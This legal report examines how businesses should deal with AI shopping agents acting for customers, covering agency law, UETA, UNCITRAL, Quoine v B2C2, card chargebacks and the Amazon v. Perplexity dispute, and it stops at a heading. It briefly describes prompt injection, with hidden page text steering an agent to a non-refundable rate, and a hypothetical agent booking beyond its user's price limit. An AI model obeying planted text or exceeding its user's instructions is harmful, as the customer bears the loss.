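# How a business should treat an AI agent that claims to represent a customer

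## The customer, the agent and the business

An AI agent, or agent, is software that takes actions on a person's instructions. It can browse websites, fill in forms, place orders, cancel subscriptions and file complaints. Consumers use agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the company that supplies the software is the agent provider. When an agent tries to buy or cancel something for a customer at an online shop, an airline or a bank, the business has to decide whether to deal with it and on what terms. Much of the relevant law is older than the technology. In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher point out that the rules on false advertising and mandatory disclosure both assume that a person thinks about the transaction at some point.

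Orders placed by agents are still small in total value, but they have grown very fast from almost nothing. The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in such orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026, according to a New York Times figure cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe handled $40 billion in payments of every kind over the same days of 2025, so agents accounted for roughly one dollar in two thousand. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by the fraud-prevention firm Forter across the merchants it serves, put agent orders in the same week at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season.

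### Ana's hotel room

Suppose a customer, Ana, tells her agent to book a refundable hotel room for at most $200. The agent finds a hotel offering the same room for $170 non-refundable or $195 refundable. Only the refundable rate fits her instruction, but nobody at the hotel has met Ana or heard what she told her agent.

Travel is a realistic setting for an agent acting on a customer's behalf. Flights, travel and lodging made up more than 40% of what agents spent through Stripe in early and mid-November 2026, before the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales began, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026).

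### Who has a contract with whom

Ana has a contract with the agent provider, even if the agent is free, because she accepted the terms of service when she signed up. Those terms usually cover what the agent may do for her and who bears the loss when it goes wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a think tank's review of shopping agents and US law, describes terms in which providers disclaim responsibility for purchases from outside merchants. It adds that a term making the user fully responsible might fail in court as unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Providers also make public assurances about how their agents behave. 林 (2026), in *Meta 旗下 AI 助理 Muse 橫掃電商訂單 囊括逾半自動下單市占*, reports that Meta says Muse places an order, sends a message or books a ticket only with the user's explicit authorization. The hotel is not a party to any of this. It has probably never read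 the terms, and it cannot check whether the agent asked Ana before acting.

Ana and the hotel usually have no contract until there is a booking. If she belongs to the hotel's loyalty scheme, she has already accepted the scheme's terms, which may restrict automated access to her account. Otherwise the booking has to create the contract, and the rules about authority and error determine whether an agent's click can do that for Ana. Even before there is a contract, consumer protection law requires the hotel to give honest prices and descriptions to people who are only looking.

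The hotel and the agent provider may have a detailed agreement or none at all. The British airline easyJet has announced an integration with Muse to let travellers search for flights, compare fares and book through the agent. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes similar arrangements between Walmart and Google and between Target and OpenAI. Such an agreement can settle in advance how the agent identifies itself and who handles a refund. Without one, the nearest thing to a contract is the terms of use on the hotel's website, which the provider may never have accepted.

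Amazon restricted access to its store for Meta's agent, Muse, and by late November 2026 executives of the two companies were negotiating over lifting the block. According to 林, the main sticking points were how to share advertising revenue and who controls the search results. An Amazon customer who uses Muse takes no part in those talks, though their outcome decides whether her agent can shop there. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the wider dispute as one over who owns the direct relationship with the consumer. So some of the reasons a business gives for refusing an agent may concern competition with the agent's provider and have little to do with risk to the customer.

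Some companies act as the agent provider in some transactions and the business in others. With Amazon's Buy For Me feature, Amazon's own agent buys from other merchants by sending them a shopper's payment and address details. In that transaction, Amazon is the agent provider and the other merchant is in the same position as the hotel.

### AI agents and legal agents

Lawyers used the word "agent" before AI developers did. In law, an agent is a person or company with the power to act for another, called the principal. Examples include a travel agency that books in a client's name and a lawyer who settles a client's claim. Legal agents owe duties to their principals and can be sued if they exceed their authority.

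None of that applies to software. An AI agent is not a legal person in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom, so it cannot own money, owe a debt or go to court. American law uses the term "electronic agent", which can be confusing. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, defines it as "a computer program or an electronic or other automated means" that someone uses to act or respond without a human reviewing each step. Ana's agent fits this definition well enough, but the definition describes a thing that a person uses and does not make it a legal agent.

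Whether the company behind the software is Ana's legal agent depends on the design, according to *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*, in which the American consumer group Consumer Reports considers how it might build its own agent. If the software works with Ana's own login, it is an extension of Ana, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. If the provider runs the software under its own identity, with permissions Ana has granted, the provider is the legal agent and Ana is the principal. The provider may then owe her a duty of reasonable care. This is an advocate's reading, and the disclaimers in providers' terms weigh against it.

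The difference has practical consequences for the hotel. If the software is only Ana's tool, the hotel is dealing with Ana, much as if she had typed the booking herself. If the provider is her legal agent, the hotel is dealing with her through a company that has its own duties, and the hotel may have a claim against that company if the company never had Ana's permission.

Either way, nobody can owe a duty to the agent. Saying that a business should be honest with agents, or should let them in, is convenient shorthand for a duty to a person or company about how the business treats the software. If the hotel's page misleads the agent about the cancellation terms, Ana is the one who loses money. If the hotel has promised Meta a working connection and then cuts it off, it wrongs Meta, and perhaps Ana too. A receptionist who is curt with a synthetic voice on the telephone wrongs nobody, unless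 Ana loses her room over it. The agent can't owe the hotel anything either, so if it runs up a bill, the hotel has to seek payment from Ana or the provider.

### How the agent reaches the hotel, and what the hotel can see

An agent can work in the browser on Ana's laptop, where she has already signed in to the loyalty scheme. Its clicks carry the same login cookie as hers (the small file the site uses to recognise her) and come from the same home internet address. The hotel may be unable to tell the agent from Ana unless the browser announces the agent or the clicks come faster than a person could make them. Consumer Reports calls this arrangement "full authentication". Its great advantage is that it works on today's websites without anyone's cooperation. However, it lets the software do everything Ana can do with her account, and Consumer Reports notes that regulators have discouraged the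 practice for that reason.

Alternatively, the provider runs a browser on its own servers. The hotel then sees a visit from a data centre, which looks much like a visit from a price scraper or card thief. It can often tell that the visitor is software, but not whose. If the agent signs in with Ana's password, the hotel can connect the visit to her account. If it checks out as a guest, the hotel has only the name, email address and card number in the form. Some agents now attach a cryptographic signature to each request, using schemes such as Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, so that a site can confirm which agent is calling. The signature doesn't show what Ana asked the agent to do.

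In both cases the agent uses the hotel's ordinary web pages, and Forter counts the two together. The share of agent orders on its network that went through stores' own pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September 2026 to 80% in the week of 23 November. The rise coincided with the arrival of Muse, which Forter first detected in late September and which placed 53% of agent orders in the last full week of November. Forter sells merchants a way to sort good orders from bad, and its network covers only part of the market. Still, so large a rise suggests that most agents now use the pages built for people.

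The other 20% came through a commerce protocol, a shared technical format that lets an agent use a store's checkout directly. ChatGPT uses OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Google's agent uses Google's Universal Commerce Protocol. The hotel sees much more this way, because the order arrives in labelled fields from a provider it can identify. Some protocols also include a mandate, which is a digitally signed record of what the customer has allowed the agent to buy. But the hotel must adopt the protocol first, so it has in effect already agreed to accept agents that arrive by this route.

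An agent can also phone the front desk with a synthetic voice or type into the chat window on the hotel's site. PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026) observes that phone lines, like browsers, were built on the assumption that a person would be at the other end. The receptionist has only the number on the display and whatever the caller chooses to say. If the voice says it is calling for Ana, the hotel is in roughly the same position as when a secretary or husband calls to book, except that it may not realise the caller is a machine.

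Payment gives the hotel one more clue. Many agents pay through a digital wallet, and Stripe's wallet, Link, served about 200 agents by October 2026, according to Konrad (2026), in *Data*. OpenAI's Wallet, released in November, lets an agent pay within limits the customer sets. A $200 cap would stop Ana's agent from paying for a $240 room, but it would still allow the $170 non-refundable rate, because the cap doesn't cover cancellation terms.

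Even a business that recognises an agent may not learn whether the visit led to a sale. Retailers cannot yet connect agents' visits to sales, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026). If Ana's agent compares twenty hotels on Monday and she books one of them herself on Tuesday, the hotel may not be able to link her booking to the agent's visit.

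### What the hotel has to settle

With the agent on its booking page, the hotel faces five questions.

- Is the agent really Ana's? Someone with her stolen card could run the same software and type the same name. Forter warns merchants that fraud rings use the same tools as honest shoppers, and it also warns them that blanket tests for automated browsers turn real customers away.

- May the hotel turn the agent away? Retailers already differ on this, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports, and Amazon blocks outside agents. A refusal leaves Ana free to book in person. That may be a small burden for her and a large one for a customer who relies on the agent because of a disability.

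- Whom must the hotel inform? It has to disclose the cancellation terms and the full price before the sale. If the agent has read them and Ana has not, it is uncertain whether the hotel has told her anything. The hotel may also have no means of reaching her except through the agent.

- Does the booking bind Ana? Suppose the agent takes the $170 rate, and she then falls ill and wants her money back. Mistakes of this sort are common. Visa had 22 agents make 15 shopping trips each for everyday goods in the autumn of 2026, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion, as Wahba reports. Somebody has to bear the $170, and the candidates are Ana, the hotel and the agent provider.

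- What may the hotel show the agent? It could quote agents a higher price than it quotes people. It could tick the non-refundable box in advance, which is a dark pattern, an interface design that tricks or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make. It could also put a line of text in the page, invisible to Ana, that tells any agent reading it to choose the non-refundable rate. Engineers call that last trick prompt injection: the agent takes the planted text for an instruction, and Ana, looking at the same page, would see nothing wrong with it.

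## When an agent's purchase binds the customer

Suppose Ana told her agent to find a refundable room for at most $200, but the hotel's cheaper rooms have sold out. The agent books the last room, which is non-refundable and costs $260, and pays with her card. Ana reads the confirmation email that evening and wants her money back. The hotel displayed its price and conditions clearly and accepted an order in her name.

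Whether Ana owes the $260 depends first on how the law classifies the software. If a court compares the agent to a human assistant, the rules on authority apply and Ana has a decent defence. She loses most of that defence if the court treats the agent as a tool, which is the view American statutes favour.

### If a person had made the booking

American courts take many of their rules on legal agents from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). It is a summary of judge-made law, not a statute, and was written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. An example with a human agent instead of software shows how its rules work. Ana pays an assistant, Ben, to arrange her travel.

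Ben has actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what Ana has said or done, that she wants him to do what he is doing. This standard can leave room for judgment. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The employer doesn't name a courier, and the assistant picks FedEx at $150 over UPS at $100 and the US Postal Service at $75. The assistant probably has implied authority to do so, because the instruction set a deadline but no budget. Ben doesn't have that latitude with the $260 room, because it breaks both the price ceiling and the condition Ana gave him.

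Apparent authority protects the hotel if it reasonably believes, because of something Ana herself said or did, that Ben may act for her. If Ana once phoned to say that Ben handles her bookings, the $260 booking binds her even though he disobeyed her limit, because the hotel never heard about it. She can then bring a claim against Ben, who owed her a duty to stay within his actual authority.

Ben cannot make Ana liable just by ringing the hotel and saying that he books for her, because the hotel has learned nothing from Ana. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* blurs this point when it illustrates apparent authority with a bar manager who tells a distributor that she may sign contracts for the bar. Under the Restatement, her statement adds nothing, because the bar's owner created her apparent authority by giving her a manager's job. Likewise, an AI agent's message that it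 acts for Ana cannot by itself make her liable.

A narrower rule, called estoppel, can make Ana liable even if she never presented Ben as her assistant. The hotel would have to show that she carelessly led it to believe he was her assistant, or that she knew of this belief and did nothing to correct it. It would also have to show that relying on the belief left it worse off, perhaps because it turned another guest away.

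If Ben had neither kind of authority, Ana can still adopt the booking afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. She can do so in words or by conduct, for example by checking in. She must know the important facts when she does it, and she has to accept the whole bargain, so she can't keep the room and insist on paying $200.

If she rejects the booking, the hotel has a claim against Ben. Someone who makes a contract in another person's name implicitly promises that he has the authority to make it. If Ben breaks this promise, known as a warranty of authority, he owes the hotel its loss, including the profit it expected from the booking. He is not liable if the hotel knew that he lacked authority, or if he made clear that he was not promising he had it.

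The Restatement also sets out when telling Ben counts as telling Ana. If Ben has actual or apparent authority to receive messages about the booking, notifying him that the rate is non-refundable counts as notifying her. The law also treats Ana as knowing any fact that Ben knows and that matters to his work for her, even if he forgot to tell her. The hotel's notice to Ben doesn't count as notice to Ana if the hotel knows that he is working against her.

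### Which of these rules survive when the "agent" is software

The Restatement's official commentary, which Powell quotes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, states that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or ...". The commentary classes programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, but limits this to programs "at present", meaning in 2006. Powell argues that autonomous systems no longer fit this description because they can respond to events that nobody anticipated, and that agency law should recognise them as persons. This would do little for the hotel unless somebody also gave the software money to pay damages.

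Desai and Riedl argue that software should not count as a legal agent at all. A legal agent has to consent to act for a principal, and software cannot consent. The law also controls legal agents largely through the threat of lost pay and damages, which does not deter a program. They prefer to treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. For example, a human assistant may hide the limits of his authority, but developers can build software that always discloses them. A signed mandate is one way to give the hotel evidence of those limits.

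The test for actual authority does not work for an AI agent, because it depends on what the legal agent reasonably believed, and a program has no beliefs in the legal sense. More importantly, if the software is Ana's tool, she made the booking herself using a program that did it badly, and there is no second person who could have exceeded their authority.

Apparent authority still applies in part, because it depends on Ana's conduct. If she signed the agent in to her loyalty account and paid for three earlier bookings it made, the hotel can cite those actions. If the agent checked out as a guest, the hotel would need other evidence that Ana set it to work.

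Ratification hardly changes, since it concerns what Ana does once she knows about the booking. Only a person can give the warranty of authority, so the hotel has a claim only if the agent provider was itself acting as Ana's legal agent. In that case, the disclaimers in the provider's terms with Ana would not protect it against the hotel, which never received them. A provider that books in its own name without mentioning Ana is in an even weaker position. Desai and Riedl explain that a legal agent who conceals the principal becomes a party to the contract, because the other side could judge the creditworthiness only of the party it knew about. The hotel could then bill the provider for the $260.

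Imputed notice is the hardest rule to transfer to AI agents. A program processed the words "non-refundable", but no person read them. A court could treat Ana like a customer who clicks "book" without reading, who is generally bound by terms that the page displayed clearly. But consumer law can require more. In *Retailers need to respond to the rise of agentic AI in commerce*, the law firm Pinsent Masons argues that under UK law, giving the required information to the AI agent is probably not enough, because the consumer has to understand it when the contract forms. The firm suggests that retailers require agents to send back confirmation from the customer. If the firm is right, the cancellation terms could bind Ana even though the hotel breached its duty to inform her.

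Under the tool theory, Ana can't argue that her assistant had no authority, and the hotel can't sue the assistant as well as Ana. Pinsent Masons expects English courts to rely on actual and apparent authority instead, which would preserve Ana's defence. But the firm accepts that software has no legal personality, and it doesn't explain how something that is not a person can hold authority.

### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

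The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, adopts the tool theory. According to its comments on section 2, which defines an electronic agent, whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". The Act applies only if the parties have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances, and an online booking would normally be enough.

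Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. This covers Ana's booking, because the hotel's booking engine is also an electronic agent. The drafters reasoned that the human intention needed for a contract comes from people programming and using the machines. They left the contract's terms to ordinary contract law.

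Under section 9, an electronic record such as the booking is attributable to Ana if it was her act. According to the comments, a person's acts include those of her electronic agent. The hotel may prove the booking was Ana's act in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. It could rely on her login, the wallet's identity check or the agent's log. Ana could respond with evidence of forgery or an intruder. If a thief ran the software with her stolen card, the booking was not her act, so it is not attributable to her under section 9.

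Ana might also argue that an order above her limit was not her act, but the argument is weak. It rests on an example in the comments, in which a company computer orders stock when inventory data falls "within particular parameters", whereas her agent went outside its parameters. The drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming. They foresaw that artificial intelligence might change this and expected courts to read the definition accordingly, but they didn't say what should follow for the user. Under the Act's prefatory note, however, the actions of machines bind the people who use them, whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction, and there is no exception for machines that depart from their instructions. Section 9 does leave the effect of an attributed record to the context and to other law, but unless the rules on mistake help her, Ana owes the $260.

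### Whose mistakes section 10 covers

Section 10 covers changes and errors in transmissions between the parties. Its second paragraph lets an individual cancel an order that came from a mistake "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", and no contract term can remove this right. It applies only if the other side's electronic agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must also report the mistake promptly, follow the other side's instructions to return or destroy whatever she received, and have taken no benefit from it.

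The paragraph applies to a customer who books by hand. If Ana visits the hotel's site, types 11 nights when she means 1, and the site charges her without showing a confirmation screen, she can cancel.

The Future of Privacy Forum reads the provision more broadly, as letting individuals avoid transactions that their own agents enter into if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. It therefore advises agent providers to add confirmation prompts. This reading has some merit, because if section 9 treats the agent's acts as Ana's, it seems odd not to treat its errors as hers too.

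The text weighs against it, however. The Act defines an electronic agent as one that operates without "review or action by an individual", so the drafters used "individual" to mean a human being, not the software. Their fourth comment on section 10 is more explicit. It limits the second paragraph to human error and classes an error that results from the electronic agent as a "system error", which the section's other paragraphs cover. The West Virginia Legislature enacted the same wording in *Effect of change or error*, including the limit to an error made by the individual.

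Even under the broad reading, Ana probably could not cancel if the hotel's site showed a confirmation page. The drafters give a confirmation screen as an example of the opportunity that defeats the right to cancel. If the agent's wrong choice counts as Ana's error, its click on "confirm" should also count as her confirmation.

A different version of the argument works better where the provider runs the agent. The software may then be the provider's electronic agent, so Ana is dealing with another person's machine when she gives it instructions. Suppose she types $260 when she means $200, and the agent books without showing her the order. She has made a human error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and she might avoid the effect of her instruction. But her remedy would be against the provider, which received the instruction, and would not clearly undo the hotel booking. This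 version also doesn't help Ana in the present case, because she typed the right figure.

The first paragraph of section 10 does cover machine errors when the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it. Consumer Reports suggests that a customer and a retailer could agree on a spending limit for the customer's agent. If the hotel had promised to check with Ana before accepting any booking above $200 and then failed to, she could cancel the $260 room and the hotel would bear the loss. But the agreement has to be between Ana and the hotel, and a limit in her wallet or in the agent's settings is an arrangement with a different company.

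The third paragraph refers the remaining cases to the ordinary law of mistake. In most American states, one party's mistake undoes a contract only if it concerned a basic assumption, had a material effect on the bargain, and was not a risk that party bore. The mistaken party must also show that enforcement would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A guest paying $260 for the last room does not look like a mistake to a hotel. Ana therefore bears the loss, unless the agent sent a note with the order that read "refundable only, maximum $200", which would have given the hotel reason to know. A business that receives more information about customers' instructions may avoid more disputes, but it will find it harder to argue that it had no reason to know of a mistake.

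### E-SIGN and the UN Model Law

The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000, known as E-SIGN, matters most in New York, the one state that has not adopted the uniform act. Under section 101(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define attribution and included no counterpart to section 10 of the uniform act. If New York law governs the booking, the hotel must establish attribution under other law. Ana must rely on the general law of mistake to undo the booking, and she would probably still bear the loss.

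The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The law expressly covers non-deterministic systems, meaning those in which the same input may not always produce the same output. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL recognises that people now use systems run by third parties and have limited control over them. A model law has no force until a country enacts it.

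Article 7 starts with any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on, such as the rules of a platform that both have joined. Without one, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system to perform it. The guide directs courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The default rule and these factors point to Ana, although the provider's control over the software gives her some grounds to dispute attribution. An unexpected result is not by itself a reason to deny attribution.

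UNCITRAL uses "attribution" in article 7 only to identify the person behind the software's output. Other law, including the law of mistake, determines the consequences, including who pays. The Model Law also leaves agency law in place and does not affect any claim Ana has against the provider. The booking could therefore be attributed to Ana in her dealings with the hotel, and she could still recover her money from the company whose software made it.

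Article 8 gives Ana a possible defence, but UNCITRAL made it optional because some delegates feared that it would interfere with national contract law. Under the article, the hotel may not rely on the agent's action if Ana could not reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. The article covers both software that malfunctions and software that works as designed but produces a surprising result, so it fits her case much better than section 10 of the American act.

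She would probably still lose. The first condition depends on what a reasonable user would expect, and only 57% of the agent shopping trips in Visa's test ended well, so a court could find that a reasonable user would expect some bad bookings. The second condition probably fails too, because the hotel saw an ordinary order at an ordinary price. If the agent had booked 40 rooms for one guest, both conditions might hold, and the hotel would then bear the loss.

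The guide's starting point for article 8 is that a party using an automated system in its "trade-related activities" bears the risk of what the system does. That fits a company's purchasing software better than Ana's holiday. The European Law Institute adopted separate model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting contract terms for dealings between businesses (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026).

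### Quoine v B2C2

The leading decision on mistakes in contracts made by software is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether 13 trades on a cryptocurrency exchange, at about 250 times the market price, were valid when no human had known of them in advance.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. B2C2 traded there through software that needed little human attention. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for the software to use if the exchange's list of orders ran empty. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update its own trading program, which lost access to outside prices. On 19 April the exchange's system calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans and automatically bought ether for them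 at the best price available. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible", so reversing the trades broke its contract with B2C2 unless the trades themselves were invalid. Quoine argued that they were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a mistake by one party makes a contract void if it concerns a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of it. Courts can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

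Software has no knowledge in this sense, so the court looked to the person who programmed it. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that. The court considered the whole period from the programming until the contract was made, while the trial judge had considered only what Boonen had in mind when he wrote the software. The four judges in the majority found no such knowledge and no unconscionable conduct.

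They also found that the customers had made the wrong sort of mistake. The software had accepted the price on offer, and the customers had been wrong about how the platform would operate, which the Asia Law Network explains was an assumption behind the contract, not one of its terms. Quoine lost the contract claim, but the court reversed a separate finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

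Ana made a similar mistake in assuming that her agent would respect her limit. The agent accepted the price and cancellation terms that the hotel displayed, and the hotel employee who set the rate at $260 had no reason to think that only a confused customer would pay it. Under the majority's reasoning, Ana bears the loss.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have considered how a reasonable trader would react on learning of the trades, and he believed that trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. This test is more workable for consumers. It still wouldn't help Ana at $260, but it could at $26,000, because any hotel manager who saw that booking would suspect an error, whatever the person who programmed the prices had in mind months earlier.

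The majority's test also depends on the kind of software. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input would always produce the same output, so the court could learn a good deal from what Boonen had intended. If an AI sets a hotel's prices, the AI's programmers may have had no particular offer in mind. The unpredictability of Ana's agent matters less under this test, because the test concerns the seller's knowledge.

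The decision does not bind US or UK courts, and it concerned traders on a specialised exchange, but it is a warning for businesses that want to cancel an agent's purchase themselves. If the hotel's system sells Ana's agent a room for $2.60 by mistake, the hotel needs either a contract term that lets it cancel or a legally recognised mistake.

### Disputing the card payment

A customer who regrets a purchase often contacts her card company before she thinks about contract law. If Ana paid by credit card, the Truth in Lending Act limits her liability for unauthorized use to $50. Under the statute, use is unauthorized if someone other than the cardholder uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. The card dispute therefore also depends on agency law. If the AI agent is Ana's tool, Ana herself used the card. If the provider is her legal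 agent, the provider had permission to use the card, though not for this room.

American courts have been unsympathetic to cardholders in the second position. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held the cardholder responsible for all of it because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card. Other courts look more closely at whether the cardholder's conduct created apparent authority, but a private limit of $200 is still a poor defence. Ana's position would be better if she had set the limit with the payment company and its wallet had allowed the $260 purchase, because she could then rely on her agreement with that company.

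The Fair Credit Billing Act lets Ana dispute certain errors in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows them. These errors include unauthorized charges and charges for goods or services not delivered as agreed. If the room matches its description but not Ana's instructions to her agent, the charge qualifies only if it was unauthorized. Federal law also lets cardholders raise some claims against a merchant with the card issuer, generally for purchases over $50 made in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. Ana must first try to resolve the matter with the hotel, and she needs a valid claim against it, which the law of mistake probably does not give her.

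Debit cards offer less protection. Under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a consumer who gives someone her card or access code is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority she gave. Her liability for further transfers ends once she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. If a court treats the provider as the person to whom Ana gave access, she bears the $260 loss. If it treats the software as her tool, the transfer counts as her own. The result would differ under both the credit and the debit rules if a thief used the same software, because Ana would not have authorized anyone.

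Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard also have their own rules for chargebacks, which reverse card payments. Pinsent Masons warns that these rules assume the cardholder takes part directly, which leaves retailers exposed when an agent pays. The firm also expects some customers to blame an agent for purchases they simply regret. If Ana's bank accepts her complaint, the hotel can lose the $260 even though the booking was valid. A chargeback returns the money without cancelling the contract, so the hotel could still sue her, but few hotels would go to court over $260. To contest the chargeback, the hotel would need evidence that Ana had authorized the agent to buy, which it may not have after an ordinary guest checkout.

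## Amazon v. Perplexity and the law on unauthorized access

A hotel that worries about disputed bookings and chargebacks may prefer to keep agents out. The leading American case on whether the law will help it do so is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, a start-up whose web browser, Comet, can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the principal US law against unauthorized access to computers. It won a court order against Perplexity in March 2026 but lost it in August, when the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The Ninth Circuit hears federal appeals from California and eight other western states, where many companies that make agents have their offices.

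### The first warnings and the complaint

The dispute began before Comet's release. In November 2024, according to Retail Insight Network's report on Amazon's complaint, a Perplexity feature named Buy with Pro allegedly placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its store, and Perplexity agreed, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) writes that Amazon also told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet came out that it would not allow the company's AI products in the store.

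Perplexity released Comet in 2025 anyway, and Amazon says it first detected the browser's agent in August. Amazon at first blocked the agent, and the two companies dispute whether Perplexity then deliberately got round the block. In October Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter. Perplexity replied on 4 November with a blog post, "Bullying is Not Innovation", in which it accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying", as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported.

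Amazon sued the same day in a federal court in California, accusing Perplexity of disguising Comet as a human shopper. It compared the company to a burglar and argued that a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" was just as unlawful (MLex, *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser*, 2025).

The complaint rested on two statutes. Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984 to protect government computers and those holding national security or financial data. Since 1996 it has covered any "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate commerce and therefore an online shop's servers. To win under the part of the Act that Amazon used, a plaintiff must prove five things:

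- the defendant intentionally accessed a computer;
- it had no authorization, or went beyond the authorization it had;
- it obtained information by doing so;
- the computer was a protected one;
- the resulting loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the same wording, and this became important on appeal. The second statute, California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) of 1987, applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes access to it.

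### The March 2026 injunction

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep Comet's agent out of the store until the court had decided the case. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour the order.

Judge Maxine Chesney indicated at a hearing that the question was close, but she granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. In her view, Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, which it needed. She found that Amazon had easily passed the $5,000 threshold because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

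An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), strongly supported her reasoning. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion that rewarded users for inviting others, it caused messages to go out within Facebook to the users' friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, Power carried on, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reads the case to mean that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords. The parallel with Comet looked close, because customers had let Perplexity's software into their accounts and the software kept accessing them after Amazon told Perplexity to stop.

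The injunction never took effect. Chesney suspended it for seven days, Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit then put the injunction on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the customer's computer, as Google Chrome does. It includes an optional agent, which Perplexity calls the Assistant. Suppose Ana, signed in to her Amazon account, asks the Assistant to find a travel adapter. Her browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where Perplexity's software chooses the next step and returns an instruction. The Assistant follows the instruction in Ana's browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon, and the cycle repeats.

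Perplexity's servers therefore see Ana's Amazon pages and direct the shopping, but they never contact Amazon's servers. The judges got their clearest description of this from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and three other organisations in support of Perplexity.

Both companies accepted the outline of this account but disagreed about who was doing the shopping. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without Apple itself visiting the store. It also argued that the assistant was "mere computer software" with no intent of its own, so any intent to enter the store was the user's. Amazon answered that Safari, unlike the assistant, does not decide what to click. Perplexity had itself described the assistant as behaving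 "like an efficient human shopper", and the assistant's decisions came from Perplexity's servers.

At the hearing in June 2026, Judge Eric Tung offered another comparison, suggesting that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. According to Stockopedia, he added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

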